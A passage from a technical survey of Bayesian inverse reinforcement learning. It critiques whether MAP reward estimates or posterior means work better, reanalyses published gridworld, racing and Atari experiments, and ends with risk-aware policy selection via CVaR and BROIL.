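Choi and Kim's lemma sets $L$ to zero. The expression in brackets becomes $V^*(R)-\hat V_E(R)$. On the Bayesian side, a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ contributes $-\|R\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to the log posterior. Dividing the log posterior by β and changing its sign gives

$$\big(V^*(R)-\hat V_E(R)\big)^q+\frac{1}{2\beta\sigma^2}\|R\|^2.$$

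The two objectives are identical if $\lambda = 1/(\beta\sigma^2)$. A strong penalty therefore corresponds to a narrow prior, a low weight on the fit, or both.

The method does not work without the loss function. With exact values, neither term can be negative, and both are zero when the reward is zero. Any other reward has a positive penalty, so the algorithm returns zero regardless of the demonstrations. The MAP reward is also zero, so the equivalence still holds.

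The robot shows what the loss function contributes. Let each step cost 1 if it uses a combination of state and action that isn't in the demonstration, discounted as usual. Staying in the hall then has a total loss of 2. It earns $2h$, compared with the demonstration's $h+d$, so with $q=1$ the objective is

$$\max\big(0,\;2-(d-h)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}(h^2+d^2).$$

The zero reward now has a loss of 2, because it doesn't separate the demonstrated path from the alternative. With $\lambda=1$, the best reward is −1 for the hall and 1 for the dock, which achieves the full margin. With $\lambda=2$, it is −0.5 and 0.5, because the stronger penalty favors smaller rewards even though they achieve only half the margin. The margin also sets the scale of the reward, which the demonstrated path alone doesn't determine.

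Choi and Kim could have kept the loss function by including it in $f$. The theorem would then cover the algorithm that Ratliff and colleagues proposed. But $\exp(\beta f)$ would be harder to interpret as the probability that an expert with reward $R$ behaves as observed, because the loss measures how much the designer minds each deviation.

### MWAL

Syed and Schapire's MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning) algorithm is designed to find a policy rather than recover the reward. It continues a line of work that Abbeel and Ng began in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features and warn that their method may not find the true weights. A learner doesn't need the true weights if its policy has the same discounted feature totals as the expert's, because the two policies then have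 equal value for any weights.

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks the feature weights that make that policy look worst compared with the expert. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. A learner that plays well gets at least the expert's value for every permitted set of weights, and may get more.

The solution can be a mixture, meaning that the learner draws one of several policies at random and follows it. Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, also constructs new policies by mixing others when matching feature totals. Choi and Kim's lemma instead assumes that MWAL's policy is the optimal policy $\pi^*(R)$ of some reward, and so replaces a search over policies with a search over rewards. The replacement can fail, as a single choice between three actions shows:

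| Choice | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Worst difference from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| $y$ | 0 | 1 | −0.4 |
| $z$ (the expert's choice) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $x$ or $y$ with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

MWAL's solution is the mixture, which beats the expert by 0.1 on both features. For any permitted weights, $z$ has value 0.4 and the better of $x$ and $y$ has value at least 0.5, so the optimal action is always $x$ or $y$. If $\pi^*(R)$ has to be a single action, the fit is −0.4 for every reward, so the posterior equals the prior.

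The mixture is optimal for one reward, which gives both features a weight of 1/2, but only because $x$ and $y$ tie. The lemma holds if the fit function is evaluated at the most favourable policy in a tie, and the equal weights are then the unique MAP reward. However, the reward alone is not enough to recover MWAL's mixture, because an ordinary planner will break the tie by picking $x$ or $y$ and do worse than the expert on one of the features.

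This row is also hard to optimize with Choi and Kim's gradient method. The fit depends on the reward only through its optimal policy, which doesn't change inside a reward optimality region. The fit's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't indicate how to change the reward when the search starts in the wrong region.

### Policy matching

Neu and Szepesvári's policy matching searches for a reward whose policy resembles the expert's. It compares how often the expert took each action in each state, written $\hat\pi_E(s,a)$, with a policy $J$ derived from the reward. The optimal policy changes abruptly as the reward changes, so $J is a smooth version of it, such as the Boltzmann probabilities. The algorithm minimises the squared differences, with more weight on states that the expert visits often. Minimising this error is the same as maximising its negative, so the lemma follows.

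Choi and Kim's two papers use different weights. The 2011 paper weights each state by $\hat\mu(s)$, the frequency with which the expert visits it. The 2015 paper weights each state-action pair, so an action the expert never took has zero weight, however often the learned policy would take it.

If $J$ is the Boltzmann policy, policy matching resembles ordinary Bayesian IRL with a different measure of error. With a flat prior, squared error and the Boltzmann likelihood give the same estimate if some reward reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, because both fit best at that reward. They differ when the model can't match the frequencies. If the expert always picks an action to which the model gives a probability of 0.001, lowering that probability to 0.000001 doubles the log likelihood's penalty from 6.9 to 13.8 per observation. With two actions, the squared error rises only from 1.996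 to just under 2. Policy matching is therefore less sensitive to behaviour that a reward can't explain.

### Maximum entropy

The maximum entropy algorithm, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, is the only one of the five that was built on a probability model. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, derive it from a question about paths. Many distributions over paths have the same average feature totals as the expert's demonstrations. The algorithm chooses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as spread out as the matching condition allows. In a deterministic environment, the answer is

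$$P(\tau\mid R)=\frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'}\exp(R(\tau'))},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along path $\tau$. The learner picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the gradient for this search. When rewards are linear in the features, it is the difference between the demonstrated feature totals and those the model predicts, so it reaches zero when they match.

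The corresponding lemma is correct. The fit function is the log likelihood, so the MAP reward under a uniform prior and β = 1 is the maximum likelihood reward.

This maximum entropy likelihood assigns probabilities to whole paths, while the Boltzmann likelihood assigns them to the actions available at each step, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. The two look similar, and Osa and colleagues list Ramachandran and Amir's method, which uses the Boltzmann likelihood, under maximum entropy.

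Suppose a traveller can reach a destination by one route on the left or three on the right, all equally good. In the maximum entropy model, each route has a probability of 1/4, so the traveller goes right 75% of the time. In the Boltzmann model, the best route on each side has the same value, so the traveller goes right 50% of the time. If the learner instead observes an even split, the Boltzmann model implies that the routes are equally good. The maximum entropy model implies that each route on the right is worse by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, which offsets there being three of them. The two estimates differ even though both are MAP rewards under a flat prior, given the same data.

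The models also treat chance differently. In a random environment, Osa and colleagues multiply the exponential of a path's reward by the probabilities of its transitions. They point out that this biases the model, because it treats lucky transitions as though the expert could influence them.

For example, suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that the expert gambles 38% of the time. The path model gives a weight of $e^1 = 2.7$ to the safe path, $0.1e^5 = 14.8$ to winning and $0.9e^0 = 0.9$ to losing, so it predicts that the expert gambles 85% of the time and wins 94% of those gambles, even though the known probability of winning is 10%.

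A later version, maximum causal entropy, removes this error by modelling an expert who can't influence chance outcomes and who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly at each step. It makes the same prediction as the Boltzmann model in the gamble, but it still predicts that 75% of travellers will go right, because having three equally good routes gives a larger bonus.

### Scores that are not probabilities

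For each reward function, a likelihood must share out a total probability of 1 among all the things the expert might have done. $\exp(\beta f)$ generally doesn't. To turn it into a probability, we have to divide by

$$Z(R)=\sum_{D'}\exp\big(\beta f(D';R)\big),$$

where the sum covers every possible set of demonstrations. As with the normaliser missing from the 2007 likelihood, the learner can safely ignore $Z$ only if it is the same for all rewards. Choi and Kim write the generalised likelihood with a proportional sign and don't carry $Z$ through the proof.

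A simplified example uses the fit $\hat V_E-V^*$ and a robot that can only go to the dock and stay there or remain in the hall. Under the zero reward, both behaviours fit perfectly and score $e^0=1$, so $Z=2$. If the dock's reward is 2 higher than the hall's and β is 1, going to the dock scores 1 and remaining in the hall scores $e^{-2}=0.14$, so $Z=1.14$. After dividing by $Z$, the probability of going to the dock is 0.5 under the zero reward and 0.88 under the other. The division breaks the tie, which arose only because the zero reward gives every behaviour the best possible score.

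In this case the normalised model is a familiar one. For a single path $\tau$ in a deterministic environment, $V^*(R)$ appears in the score of every possible path, so it cancels:

$$\frac{\exp\big(\beta[R(\tau)-V^*(R)]\big)}{\sum_{\tau'}\exp\big(\beta[R(\tau')-V^*(R)]\big)}=\frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'}\exp(\beta R(\tau'))}.$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the discounted total reward of trajectory $\tau$. Apart from the discounting and the scale β, this is the maximum entropy model. Normalising the score in the first row of Choi and Kim's table therefore gives the score in the last row, which belongs to a different algorithm.

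Including the normaliser also changes the result of margin planning, even with its loss function restored. With $\beta=\sigma=1$ and $q=1$, the robot's original objective gives rewards of −1 and 1. If we again count only the two behaviours, the sum $Z$ is 0.27 for the zero reward and 1.02 for the rewards of −1 and 1. With the normaliser, the MAP rewards become −0.37 and 0.37. The best policy is still to go to the dock, but the algorithm doesn't return the normalised model's MAP reward.

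Several of these scores do not account for the amount of data. The policy matching score depends only on frequencies, so it is the same whether an expert picks $a$ in 3 of 4 choices or 300 of 400. In both cases, with β = 1, a reward that predicts $a$ 75% of the time is only 1.13 times as credible as one that predicts it 50% of the time. If the choices are independent, the likelihood ratio is 1.7 after 4 choices and about $5\times10^{22}$ after 400. The values in the first two rows are also averages over demonstrations. A designer who wants the posterior to narrow as evidence accumulates would have to raise β in proportion to the number of observations.

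It can still be reasonable to combine a score with a prior. Some statisticians defend the practice as general Bayesian updating. They multiply the prior by the exponential of a negative loss when they know what they want to minimise but don't trust any model of how the data arose. This weights the candidates coherently, but the data don't supply a natural value for β, and the weights aren't posterior probabilities under a model of the expert. A 90% weight on a group of rewards therefore doesn't mean there is a 90% probability that the group contains the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir's guarantee for the mean-optimal policy would hold only on average over those weights.

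### What the common form is good for

Writing algorithms in this form makes their assumptions easier to compare. The table shows that four of the five use a uniform prior over the permitted rewards, so the limits on those rewards matter a great deal. MWAL's limits, for example, are appropriate only if every feature is desirable or harmless. Somebody who uses MWAL for driving therefore has to define a feature such as "distance from other cars" instead of "collisions", or give collisions a negative sign.

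Reading these algorithms as MAP estimation also lets a designer change the prior and the fit function independently. Ratliff and colleagues had already suggested penalising the weights' distance from a prior guess instead of from zero, which amounts to moving the centre of the Gaussian prior. They also proposed constraints, such as making one kind of terrain cost at least twice as much as another, which amount to giving zero prior probability to weights that violate them. Choi and Kim tested new combinations by pairing the fit functions from maximum entropy and policy matching with a Gaussian prior instead of a uniform one.

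Any algorithm that returns a reward function can be written as a MAP estimator in this sense. For example, with a uniform prior and $f = -\|R-R_{\text{mean}}\|^2$, the MAP estimate is the posterior mean $R_{\text{mean}}$. The unification therefore doesn't show that the MAP reward is better than the posterior mean. Calling an algorithm a MAP estimator is informative about its quality only if the likelihood and prior are independently plausible.

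Each rewritten posterior also has a mean, which may be more useful than its peak. The robot example, with exact values and a very large β, gives two cases. In the first row of the table, the tied MAP rewards fill half of the square and include zero, while their mean is −1/3 for the hall and 1/3 for the dock. For margin planning with a prior variance of 1 and no loss function, the MAP reward is zero, while the mean is −0.56 for the hall and 0.56 for the dock. In both cases, a robot that plans with the mean goes to the dock, as the expert did.

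Ramachandran and Amir didn't treat their equivalence theorem as support for the MAP estimate, and they object to that estimate in the sentence after the theorem. Later authors have nevertheless cited the theorem alongside the case for MAP estimation. Directly after giving Choi and Kim's objection to the mean, Oh and Iyengar repeat the claim that most non-Bayesian algorithms search for the MAP reward. Oh and Iyengar's own program, which looks for unusual movements in tracking data, keeps a collection of reward functions so that it can report a level of confidence in its results.

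## Experiments that compare the two estimates

An experiment isolates the effect of the choice of estimate only if both learners have the same prior, likelihood and demonstrations, and the program calculates both estimates accurately. The earliest experiment changed several of these factors at once.

### Random problems with up to 1,000 states

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and drew the rewards from Gaussian distributions. The demonstrations came from two kinds of imperfect agent, one that learned by trial and error and nearly reached the optimal policy, and one that planned only a fixed number of steps ahead.

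Their learner used a uniform prior and estimated the posterior mean by sampling. They reported that its reward estimates were substantially closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and that its policy loss was substantially lower. They plotted the results but did not give a table.

They also argued that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns a MAP reward, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of using the mean instead, because the learners differed in other ways too. Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes that the expert never errs, which was false for both agents, and it favors sparse rewards. The sampler allowed for errors and did not favor sparse rewards. Ng and Russell's linear program also tends to push rewards to the ends of their allowed range, which can increase their distance from the true reward without changing the policy.

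A second experiment in the same paper shows that the prior alone can make a large difference. The learner inferred rewards in adventure games, where an agent searches a dungeon for treasure while avoiding guards and traps. Similar states in these games often have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it doesn't matter whether a door is locked. An "Ising" prior, which links the rewards of neighbouring states, gave significantly better results than a uniform or Gaussian prior.

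### The 2011 gridworlds

Choi and Kim gave both learners the same prior and likelihood. Their agent could move in four directions on a grid of 24 by 24 or 32 by 32 cells, and each move had a 30% chance of failing and going in a random direction instead. They divided the grid into square blocks, each with its own reward weight, so smaller blocks meant more weights to learn. Each data set held 10 recordings of an optimal expert, each 50 steps long, and they averaged the results over 10 data sets.

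One learner estimated the posterior mean with Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, and the other looked for the MAP reward by gradient ascent. In the table, value loss is the value that the learned policy gives up under the true reward, and weight error is the straight-line distance between the learned and true weights:

| Prior | Grid | Weights | Value loss, mean | Value loss, MAP | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP |
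|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 24 × 24 | 36 | 2.21 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Gaussian | 24 × 24 | 144 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Gaussian | 32 × 32 | 64 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian | 32 × 32 | 256 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Uniform | 24 × 24 | 36 | 1.38 | 0.13 | 3.27 | 4.45 |
| Uniform | 24 × 24 | 144 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 5.67 | 8.46 |
| Uniform | 32 × 32 | 64 | 0.35 | 1.63 | 3.78 | 5.68 |
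| Uniform | 32 × 32 | 256 | 2.24 | 1.34 | 7.89 | 10.50 |

Choi and Kim's claim that the MAP method was "consistently better" on both measures holds with the Gaussian prior but not with the uniform prior. With the uniform prior, the mean has the smaller weight error in all four cases and the smaller value loss in one.

The MAP reward's biggest lead with the Gaussian prior, a loss of 0.16 against the posterior mean's 2.21, is odd because the mean's loss was only 0.54 on the same grid with 144 weights, four times as many to learn from the same amount of data. The paper gives no standard errors for these figures, and one or two bad runs out of ten could explain the 2.21. Without that case, the average losses with the Gaussian prior are 0.65 for the mean and 0.54 for the MAP reward. Maximum margin planning had losses between 8.9 and 16.3 in the same tests.

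Choi and Kim drew the true weights from the same Gaussian distribution that served as the prior. If the expert had also followed the Boltzmann model, Ramachandran and Amir's theorem would favour the exact posterior mean. But the expert made no mistakes, so it did not fit that model. The MAP learner's lead could therefore be due to the wrong model of the expert, inaccurate sampling or chance.

### Weight errors close to those of a blank guess

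The weight errors are poor evidence of how well either learner recovered the reward. Choi and Kim describe the true weights as Gaussian with a variance of 0.1, which implies a standard deviation of 0.32. Their results make more sense if 0.1 was the standard deviation. A learner that ignored the demonstrations and guessed 0 for every weight would then have an error of about 0.1 times the square root of the number of weights:

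| Weights | All-zero guess, if 0.1 is the standard deviation | All-zero guess, if 0.1 is the variance | MAP, Gaussian prior | Maximum margin planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 144 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| 256 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 1.62 | 1.61 |
| 576 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 2.40 | 2.38 |
| 1,024 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

This reading is an inference, but two facts support it. With 1,024 weights, each cell has its own weight, and 500 recorded steps can visit fewer than half of the cells. A learner probably couldn't reduce the error from 10.1 to 3.17 with so little data. Maximum margin planning also had an error of 3.17, yet its policy lost 8.87 in value, compared with 0.87 for the MAP reward.

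If the inference is right, the mean and the MAP reward were both further from the truth than an all-zero guess in all four cases with the Gaussian prior. When the prior and likelihood are correct, an exact posterior mean can't have a higher expected squared error than an all-zero guess, so the model or the sampling was probably wrong. The value losses were small, so the learned weights were still useful for planning.

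### Computing time and the racing task

The MAP method was clearly faster. Choi and Kim report that the sampler took much longer to converge on the 24 by 24 grid, and that the gap grew when they increased the number of weights from 36 to 144. The sampler needed many more iterations, and each one required solving the MDP for a new reward function. They give no posterior-mean results for 576 or 1,024 weights, where the gradient method with a Gaussian prior had losses of only 0.40 and 0.87.

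The other test was a car race with 3,150 states, each a combination of position and velocity. The car's controls worked 90% of the time at low speed and 60% at high speed. The reward had five weights, for reaching a goal, leaving the track, and being on the track at zero, low or high speed. Both learners had the same prior, with the goal weight centred on its true value of 1 and the others on 0. The test used ten data sets of five recordings for each of two experts.

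Both learners recovered the preferences of an expert who liked to drive slowly. For an expert who liked to drive fast, the results were:

| | Goal weight | High-speed weight | Steps to goal | Steps at high speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | 1.00 | 0.10 | 20.4 | 12.4 |
| Posterior mean | 0.96 | 0.32 | 33.0 | 22.2 |
| MAP reward | 1.00 | 0.29 | 24.8 | 16.0 |

The differences in the last two columns are statistically significant at the 95% level. Choi and Kim attribute them to the ratio of the high-speed weight to the goal weight, which is 0.33 for the mean reward and 0.29 for the MAP reward. Both estimates are poor, at about three times the true ratio of 0.10, but the small difference between them led to a large difference in behaviour.

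The step counts measure how closely the car imitated the expert but not how much value it lost, which the paper doesn't report for this task. The fast expert's true reward includes 0.1 for each high-speed step on the track, which offsets some of the value lost by arriving late.

### Stopping the sampler early

In 2015, Choi and Kim repeated the gridworld comparison with more data. On the 24 by 24 grid, the learners observed 11,520 actions (240 recordings of 48 steps) instead of 500. Choi and Kim drew reward weights for a random 30% of the 144 blocks from a standard normal distribution, presumably leaving the others at zero. The mean and MAP learners used a standard normal prior for every weight and assumed $\beta = 1$, although the expert was optimal.

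Choi and Kim ran the gradient search for the MAP estimate until it converged, but stopped the sampler for the posterior mean after 20,000 iterations. Over 20 runs, the policies from the gradient search lost less value than those from the sampler. Choi and Kim conclude that the MAP estimate is more effective than the posterior mean.

Stopping a sampling run too early can make the posterior mean look worse than it is. The sampler starts at some reward function, proposes small random steps, and accepts or rejects each one according to the posterior density. The average of the rewards it visits depends heavily on the starting point until the sampler has explored the posterior thoroughly, and only then approaches the posterior mean.

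For example, suppose that the posterior for each of 144 weights is an independent normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that each iteration changes one weight by 0.05. In 20,000 iterations, the sampler changes each weight about 139 times, so a weight typically drifts by only $0.05 \times \sqrt{139} = 0.59$. Even if the sampler starts at a typical point of the posterior, the average of its samples has an error of about 0.97 per weight, barely less than the error of 1 from a single random draw from the posterior. If the exact means of two weights differ by 0.5, the estimated means will be in the wrong order 36% of the time.

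Larger steps would solve the problem in this example, but when the data are informative, the sampler rejects most large steps. The paper doesn't give the step size, so the actual error could have been much smaller. Still, 11,520 observations should normally bring the exact mean and the MAP reward close together, so the sampler is a likely source of any large gap.

The 2011 weight errors are also consistent with poor sampling. If the uniform prior ran from −1 to 1, a single random draw from it would have had an error of about 3.5 at 36 weights and 9.4 at 256. The supposed posterior mean had errors of 3.27 and 7.89. An exact mean would have kept weights near 0 where the data barely constrained them. However, demonstrations that push many weights towards the limits of the prior could also produce large errors, so these figures don't establish that the sampling was poor.

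The posterior mean can work well in problems small enough to sample easily when $\beta$ suits the expert. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, tested it on 100 random grids of 6 by 6 cells with only four reward weights. They gave the learner optimal demonstrations and set $\beta$ to 50, a much better match for an optimal expert than 1. The average policy loss was 0.044 with two demonstrations and 0.006 with thirty. When they replaced the demonstrations with random behaviour, the loss was about 3. They didn't test the MAP reward on these grids.

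A researcher can check for unfinished sampling by starting several runs at different rewards and comparing their averages. Ramachandran and Amir ran a related check in 2007 by plotting samples for two states of a 16-state problem, and found them close to the true distribution. This doesn't show that their sampler was accurate with 1,000 states.

### Learning β from the data

Another weakness of the 2015 comparison was its fixed value of $\beta$. Choi and Kim proposed a hierarchical model that avoids this by treating $\beta$ as unknown, with a prior density of $e^{-\beta}$. They search for the most probable combination of $\beta$ and reward weights.

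The model also learns how large the weights are likely to be. Each weight $w$ has a normal prior, but the mean and variance of that prior are themselves unknown and have their own distribution. Averaging over them with the settings that Choi and Kim used gives

$$p(w) \propto \Big(1+\frac{w^2}{4}\Big)^{-3/2}.$$

This density has heavier tails than a normal distribution, so it penalises large weights less. In the gradient of the log posterior, a standard normal prior pulls a weight towards zero with strength $w$, while the hierarchical prior pulls with strength $3w/(4+w^2)$. For a weight of 1, the pulls are 1 and 0.6, and for a weight of 5, they are 5 and 0.52. The hierarchical model can therefore keep a few large weights if the data support them.

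With optimal experts, the hierarchical model lost significantly less value than the ordinary MAP method and did almost as well as the maximum entropy algorithm. Choi and Kim attribute this partly to the model's estimate of $\beta$, which was well above 1 because the demonstrations contained no mistakes. However, the estimate depends on more than the expert's reliability, because raising $\beta$ has the same effect on the likelihood as scaling up the weights, and only the priors distinguish the two.

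In the tests where the expert picked at random among actions within a distance $\epsilon$ of the best, the ordinary MAP method lost the least value at an intermediate $\epsilon$, where $\beta = 1$ was about right. It did worse than maximum entropy for small $\epsilon$ and better for large $\epsilon$. The hierarchical model beat both at every $\epsilon$.

Choi and Kim didn't include a posterior mean that also averages over $\beta$. This omission favours the MAP estimate in problems where the mean is more sensitive to a wrong $\beta$, such as the five-state chain. They also didn't include a posterior mean in their test on real data, where they predicted the routes of 1,861 taxi trips on a network of 20,518 road segments. The hierarchical model made the most accurate predictions, followed by the ordinary MAP method. Both did better than maximum entropy and a simple reward based on how often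 drivers used each type of road.

### Atari games

Two experiments with Atari video games took both estimates from the same set of samples. They used Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), a method that learns from rankings of demonstrations instead of individual actions. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along a recording $\tau$, the probability that recording $j$ ranks above recording $i$ is

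$$\frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau_j))}{\exp(\beta R(\tau_i))+\exp(\beta R(\tau_j))}.$$

This likelihood doesn't contain $Q^*$, so the program doesn't have to plan for each candidate reward. A neural network first converts the screen into about 64 features, and the sampler learns only their weights. Brown and colleagues could draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. They estimate that a single sample from ordinary Bayesian IRL would take more than ten hours on a powerful graphics processor.

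The learner saw 12 mediocre recordings of each game and how they ranked, but not their scores. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then trained one policy on the posterior mean reward and another on the MAP reward. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, report the first version of this experiment. The 2020 version used different features and twice as many samples. The table gives the average game scores over 30 attempts:

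| Game | Best demonstration | Mean, 2019 | MAP, 2019 | Mean, 2020 | MAP, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 879 | 1,843 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 393 | 420 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 450 | 570 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 967 | 571 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,438 | 1,440 | 1,119 | 961 |

The MAP reward led in four of the five games in 2019, though barely in Space Invaders. In 2020, the posterior-mean reward led in three, with its largest lead in Enduro, where the MAP reward had been ahead a year earlier. Of the 2020 differences, only those in Enduro and Seaquest are clearly too large to be chance, given how much scores varied between attempts. Even those may partly reflect luck in training, because repeated attempts by one trained policy don't show how much the result would vary if PPO trained the policy again.

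There is also some doubt about which estimate scored higher in the 2020 paper. An appendix table repeats the main table's scores with the labels "mean" and "MAP" swapped, and a sentence about Enduro agrees with the swapped labels. The mean probably scored higher, because the main table and a separate appendix table for Enduro both show that result.

The choice of features had a larger effect than the choice of estimate. When Brown and colleagues trained the features only to predict the rankings, the two estimates gave scores within about 12% of each other in every game. Both scores fell below 200 in Beam Rider and to zero in Enduro when they left the rankings out of the feature training.

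These experiments don't test Ramachandran and Amir's theorem directly, because PPO doesn't necessarily find the optimal policy for a reward. In the 2019 version of Breakout, the policy trained on the mean reward had an expected total reward of 88 under the posterior. A policy that never released the ball had an expected total of 6,256, because it could collect small rewards for as long as the game lasted. A policy's expected reward under the posterior equals its reward under the posterior mean, so PPO was far from the best undiscounted total for the reward it was trained on. A better optimiser of that total might have learned to do nothing and scored 0 in the actual game.

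### Near-exact posteriors in small gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tested the posterior mean under conditions much closer to those of the theorem. They generated 100 random 8-by-8 grids and drew each cell's reward from the same normal distribution that the learner used as its prior. The expert followed the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 2$, and the learner was given this value. The learner was also given five demonstrations of up to five steps each, so the expert visited at most 25 of the 64 cells.

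They drew 5,000 samples from the posterior with ValueWalk, a sampler accurate enough on a problem of this size to serve as their reference. They also tested two faster variational inference methods, their own QVIRL and the older AVRIL. For each posterior, they found one policy that was optimal for the mean reward and another that maximised conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average return in the worst 10% of cases.

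In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 that of the optimal policy, both under the true reward. The last two columns use the ValueWalk posterior to evaluate every policy:

| Policy | Return under true reward | Expected return under posterior | CVaR under posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
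| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
| Random | 0.0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

As the theorem predicts, the mean-optimal policy has the highest expected return under the posterior. The policy that is optimal for the true reward gets only 64.0 by that measure because it goes through cells that the expert never visited. These cells are safe under the true reward, but the learner has to allow for the chance that they carry large penalties. A learner that reproduced this policy would therefore have done so by luck rather than by using its evidence better.

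The mean-optimal policy's return is 112.1 under the posterior but 75.4 under the true reward. If the prior and likelihood were exactly right, the two would be equal on average before normalisation, because the true reward would be a typical draw from the posterior. Rescaling each grid by its own true reward may explain part of the gap. Another likely cause is that Bajgar and colleagues made the 10% of cells with the highest rewards terminal, so visiting one ended the episode. The learner was given the locations of the terminal cells, but its prior over rewards was the same for all cells. It would therefore have overestimated the rewards of the remaining cells, where an agent can stay and collect a reward at every step.

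Maximising CVaR with the ValueWalk samples raised the worst-case average from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the expected return from 112.1 to 107.7. Under the true reward, the two policies' returns differed by much less than the standard error.

The AVRIL rows show how badly a poor approximation of the posterior can affect the mean. The policy from AVRIL's posterior mean did worse than random behaviour under the true reward, while the policy from ValueWalk's scored 75.4. AVRIL was overconfident, as its 90% intervals contained the true reward of a cell only 52% of the time, compared with 89% for ValueWalk. Researchers who computed the mean only with AVRIL could easily have rejected the posterior mean itself.

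Bajgar and colleagues didn't test a MAP policy. The theorem implies that, apart from sampling error, such a policy's expected return under the posterior could not have exceeded that of the mean-optimal policy. Its return under the true reward could still have been higher or lower than 75.4, especially since the prior didn't account for the information in the terminal cells.

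## When one reward function is not enough

The mean-optimal policy has the highest expected value, but a learner may also have to account for unlikely disasters, or be able to gather more information about the reward before committing to a policy. Both cases require information about the spread of the posterior, which a single reward function doesn't contain.

### An unlikely disaster

Suppose a delivery robot can take a road worth 6 or a shortcut across an unfamiliar surface. Its posterior assigns 98% probability to a reward function under which the shortcut is worth 10, and 2% to one under which it is worth −100. The shortcut's expected value is $0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 100 = 7.8$, so a robot that plans with the mean reward takes it. A robot that plans with the MAP reward also takes it, because the shortcut is worth 10 under that reward.

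A robot that maximises CVaR looks only at the average of its worst cases. For the shortcut, the worst 5% consist of the 2% in which it is worth −100 and another 3% in which it is worth 10:

$$\frac{0.02\times(-100)+0.03\times 10}{0.05} = -34.$$

The road is worth 6 in every case, so this robot takes the road.

The mean reward isn't enough to make this choice. If the robot were certain that the shortcut was worth 7.8, the mean would be the same, but the shortcut would be better at any level of caution. Value at risk, a simpler measure, isn't enough either. It gives the outcome at the edge of the worst 5%, which is 10 for the shortcut, but doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes beyond that edge are.

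### Balancing expected return and CVaR

Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), which Brown and colleagues proposed in 2020, lets a designer choose how cautious a policy should be. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}[\psi(\pi,R)],$$

where $\psi(\pi,R)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. At $\lambda=1$ only the expected return counts, so the solution is the mean-optimal policy. At $\lambda=0$ only CVaR counts. The delivery robot's shortcut scores $7.8\lambda-34(1-\lambda)$, which exceeds 6 only if $\lambda$ is above 0.957.

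To compute the solution, BROIL uses another formula for CVaR. If $q$ is the worst fraction and $X$ the outcome, then

$$\text{CVaR}_q[X] = \max_t\Big(t-\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,t-X)]\Big).$$

For the shortcut, the best $t$ is 10, which gives $10-(0.02\times110)/0.05=-34$ again. If we represent a policy by its discounted visit counts, maximizing the whole objective is a linear program. The expected-return term uses only the mean reward, but the CVaR term uses the policy's return under every sampled reward.

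Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory machine with four stages of wear. At each stage, the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low expected cost but a small chance of a very high one, especially when the machine is old. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and measured CVaR over the worst 1%. The policy never replaced anything with $\lambda=1$, but with $\lambda=0$ it always replaced parts in the fourth stage and sometimes did so in the second and third. Intermediate policies had slightly lower expected return than the $\lambda=1$ policy but much better CVaR. The worst 1% of 2,000 samples is only 20 reward functions, so this CVaR estimate depends on far fewer samples than the mean.

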